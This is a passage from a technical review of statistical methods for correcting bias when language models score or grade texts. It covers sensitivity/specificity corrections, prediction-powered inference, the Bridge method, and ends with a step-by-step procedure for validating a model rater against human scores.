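Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of texts that a model passes. The method uses the model's sensitivity (the share of good texts it passes) and specificity (the share of bad texts it fails), both estimated from texts with human verdicts. The corrected share is

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

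where *p* is the share the model passes. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the model passes 84% of a set in which 90% of texts are good, and 54% of a set in which 40% are good. Putting either figure into the formula recovers the true share. The same error rates thus make the model seem strict on good material and lenient on bad, with no bias at exactly 75%. This is the pass/fail equivalent of compression.

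More model verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty in the error rates. With these values and a model that passes 30% of texts, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human verdicts, however many texts the model judges. Lee and colleagues found that, for the same number of human verdicts, estimates from those verdicts alone were more precise than corrected estimates from any of seven models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbot answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

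Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method tolerates a change in the mix of good and bad texts. An average offset measured on mostly weak texts can be wrong for mostly strong ones, while the error rates may stay the same. Lee and colleagues extend the method to rating scales with a table of how often the model gives each score to texts at each human level. In a simulation with six levels and a model that gave middle scores too often, 250 of 1,000 texts belonged at the fourth level. The model put 312 at that level, and the corrected estimate was 265. A seven-level scale would need 42 separate error rates, and estimating those for rarely used levels would require many more human scores.

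However, the model's error rates may differ between writers. Suppose that 60% of System A's answers are good and 65% of System B's. The model passes 90% of A's good answers but only 80% of B's, and 30% of the bad answers from either. It therefore passes 66% of A's answers and 62.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 54% for B, so the better system appears worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data, on biology questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The formula above divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends estimating it separately for each system before reusing a correction.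 Prediction-powered inference performed better in simulations, partly because it used human verdicts for each system.

### Good agreement and a false finding

Arawjo uses 860 real essays by learners of English, on four topics, to show how a difference in bias between groups can produce a false result. Trained raters' average scores for the topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). Six models also scored the essays. On average, they scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

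A researcher following common practice would have compared the models' average scores with human scores for 30 random essays per topic and found a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many papers call substantial agreement. A test on the models' scores alone would then have shown a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). With prediction-powered inference, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human scores, the corrected test was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

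Higher agreement doesn't necessarily protect against false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with five-level ratings, biased models produced the most false findings when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a more consistent model has less random error to mask a small bias, so a statistical test detects the bias and the researcher mistakes it for a real difference.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with simulated data, new instructions made a chatbot's feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but also shorter. The model used as a rater gave higher scores to longer feedback, so its scores showed no difference, although their intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.83. After correction, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points.

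The correction requires people to score a random sample of the texts. Arawjo advises scoring at least 30 texts per group, and never fewer than 15. Any adjustments to the prompt should use other texts, because the model would otherwise seem more accurate on the sample than on the rest. The paper's software package, evalstats, applies the correction to nine common tests.

### Modelling the causes of the gap

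If a model is harsh only on certain texts, a single offset is too small for those and too large for the others. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a method called Bridge that includes the suspected causes in the correction. It assumes that people and the model respond to the same underlying quality, but that other features also affect the model:

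model's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × creativity + …

The features can be anything a researcher can measure. The method first converts the model's probabilities for each level of the scale into one continuous score per text. It then uses a set of human ratings to estimate β, the γs and the points on the continuous scale where people's ratings move from one level to the next. A γ clearly different from zero means that the model treats that feature differently than people do.

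With 20 to 320 human labels and no extra features, the method improved the accuracy of six models' judgments on BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. It also brought their predicted probabilities closer to how often people gave each answer. Adding features showed that all six models gave longer answers less credit than people did on both benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave creative and engaging answers less credit. The length result fits the essay studies in which human marks rose more strongly with length than the models' did.

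These are associations, and length may stand in for something else people value, such as detail. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that the estimates can mislead if the equation leaves out an important feature. For pairwise choices, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a related method that corrects a model's confidence in many overlapping groups at once.

### How to validate a model rater

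The following procedure covers most of the problems above at modest cost.

1. Fix the exact model version, the prompt, the scale and the temperature. Settle the prompt on separate texts before collecting the human scores for the test.
2. Draw about 100 texts at random from the material the model will score, with at least 30 from each group to be compared. Have at least two trained people score every text independently, without seeing the model's scores.
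3. Plot the model's scores against the human means for each dimension, with both axes covering the full scale and the line y = x drawn in. Look for a shift, a change of slope and groups of texts that lie apart.
4. Calculate the offset and its 95% interval for each dimension and group. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the interval is about ±0.16 with 100 texts and ±0.29 with 30.
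5. Calculate the correlation with the human mean, and compare it with the ceiling set by the reliability of the human scores. Add a leave-one-rater-out comparison.
6. If the level matters, fit the simplest correction that suits the plot and test it on texts that played no part in fitting it. For a pass mark, count the wrong passes and wrong fails separately.
7. Keep at least 20 of the texts as a permanent check, or about 100 if small shifts matter. Rescore them on a schedule and after every change of model or prompt, and collect new human scores if the material itself changes.
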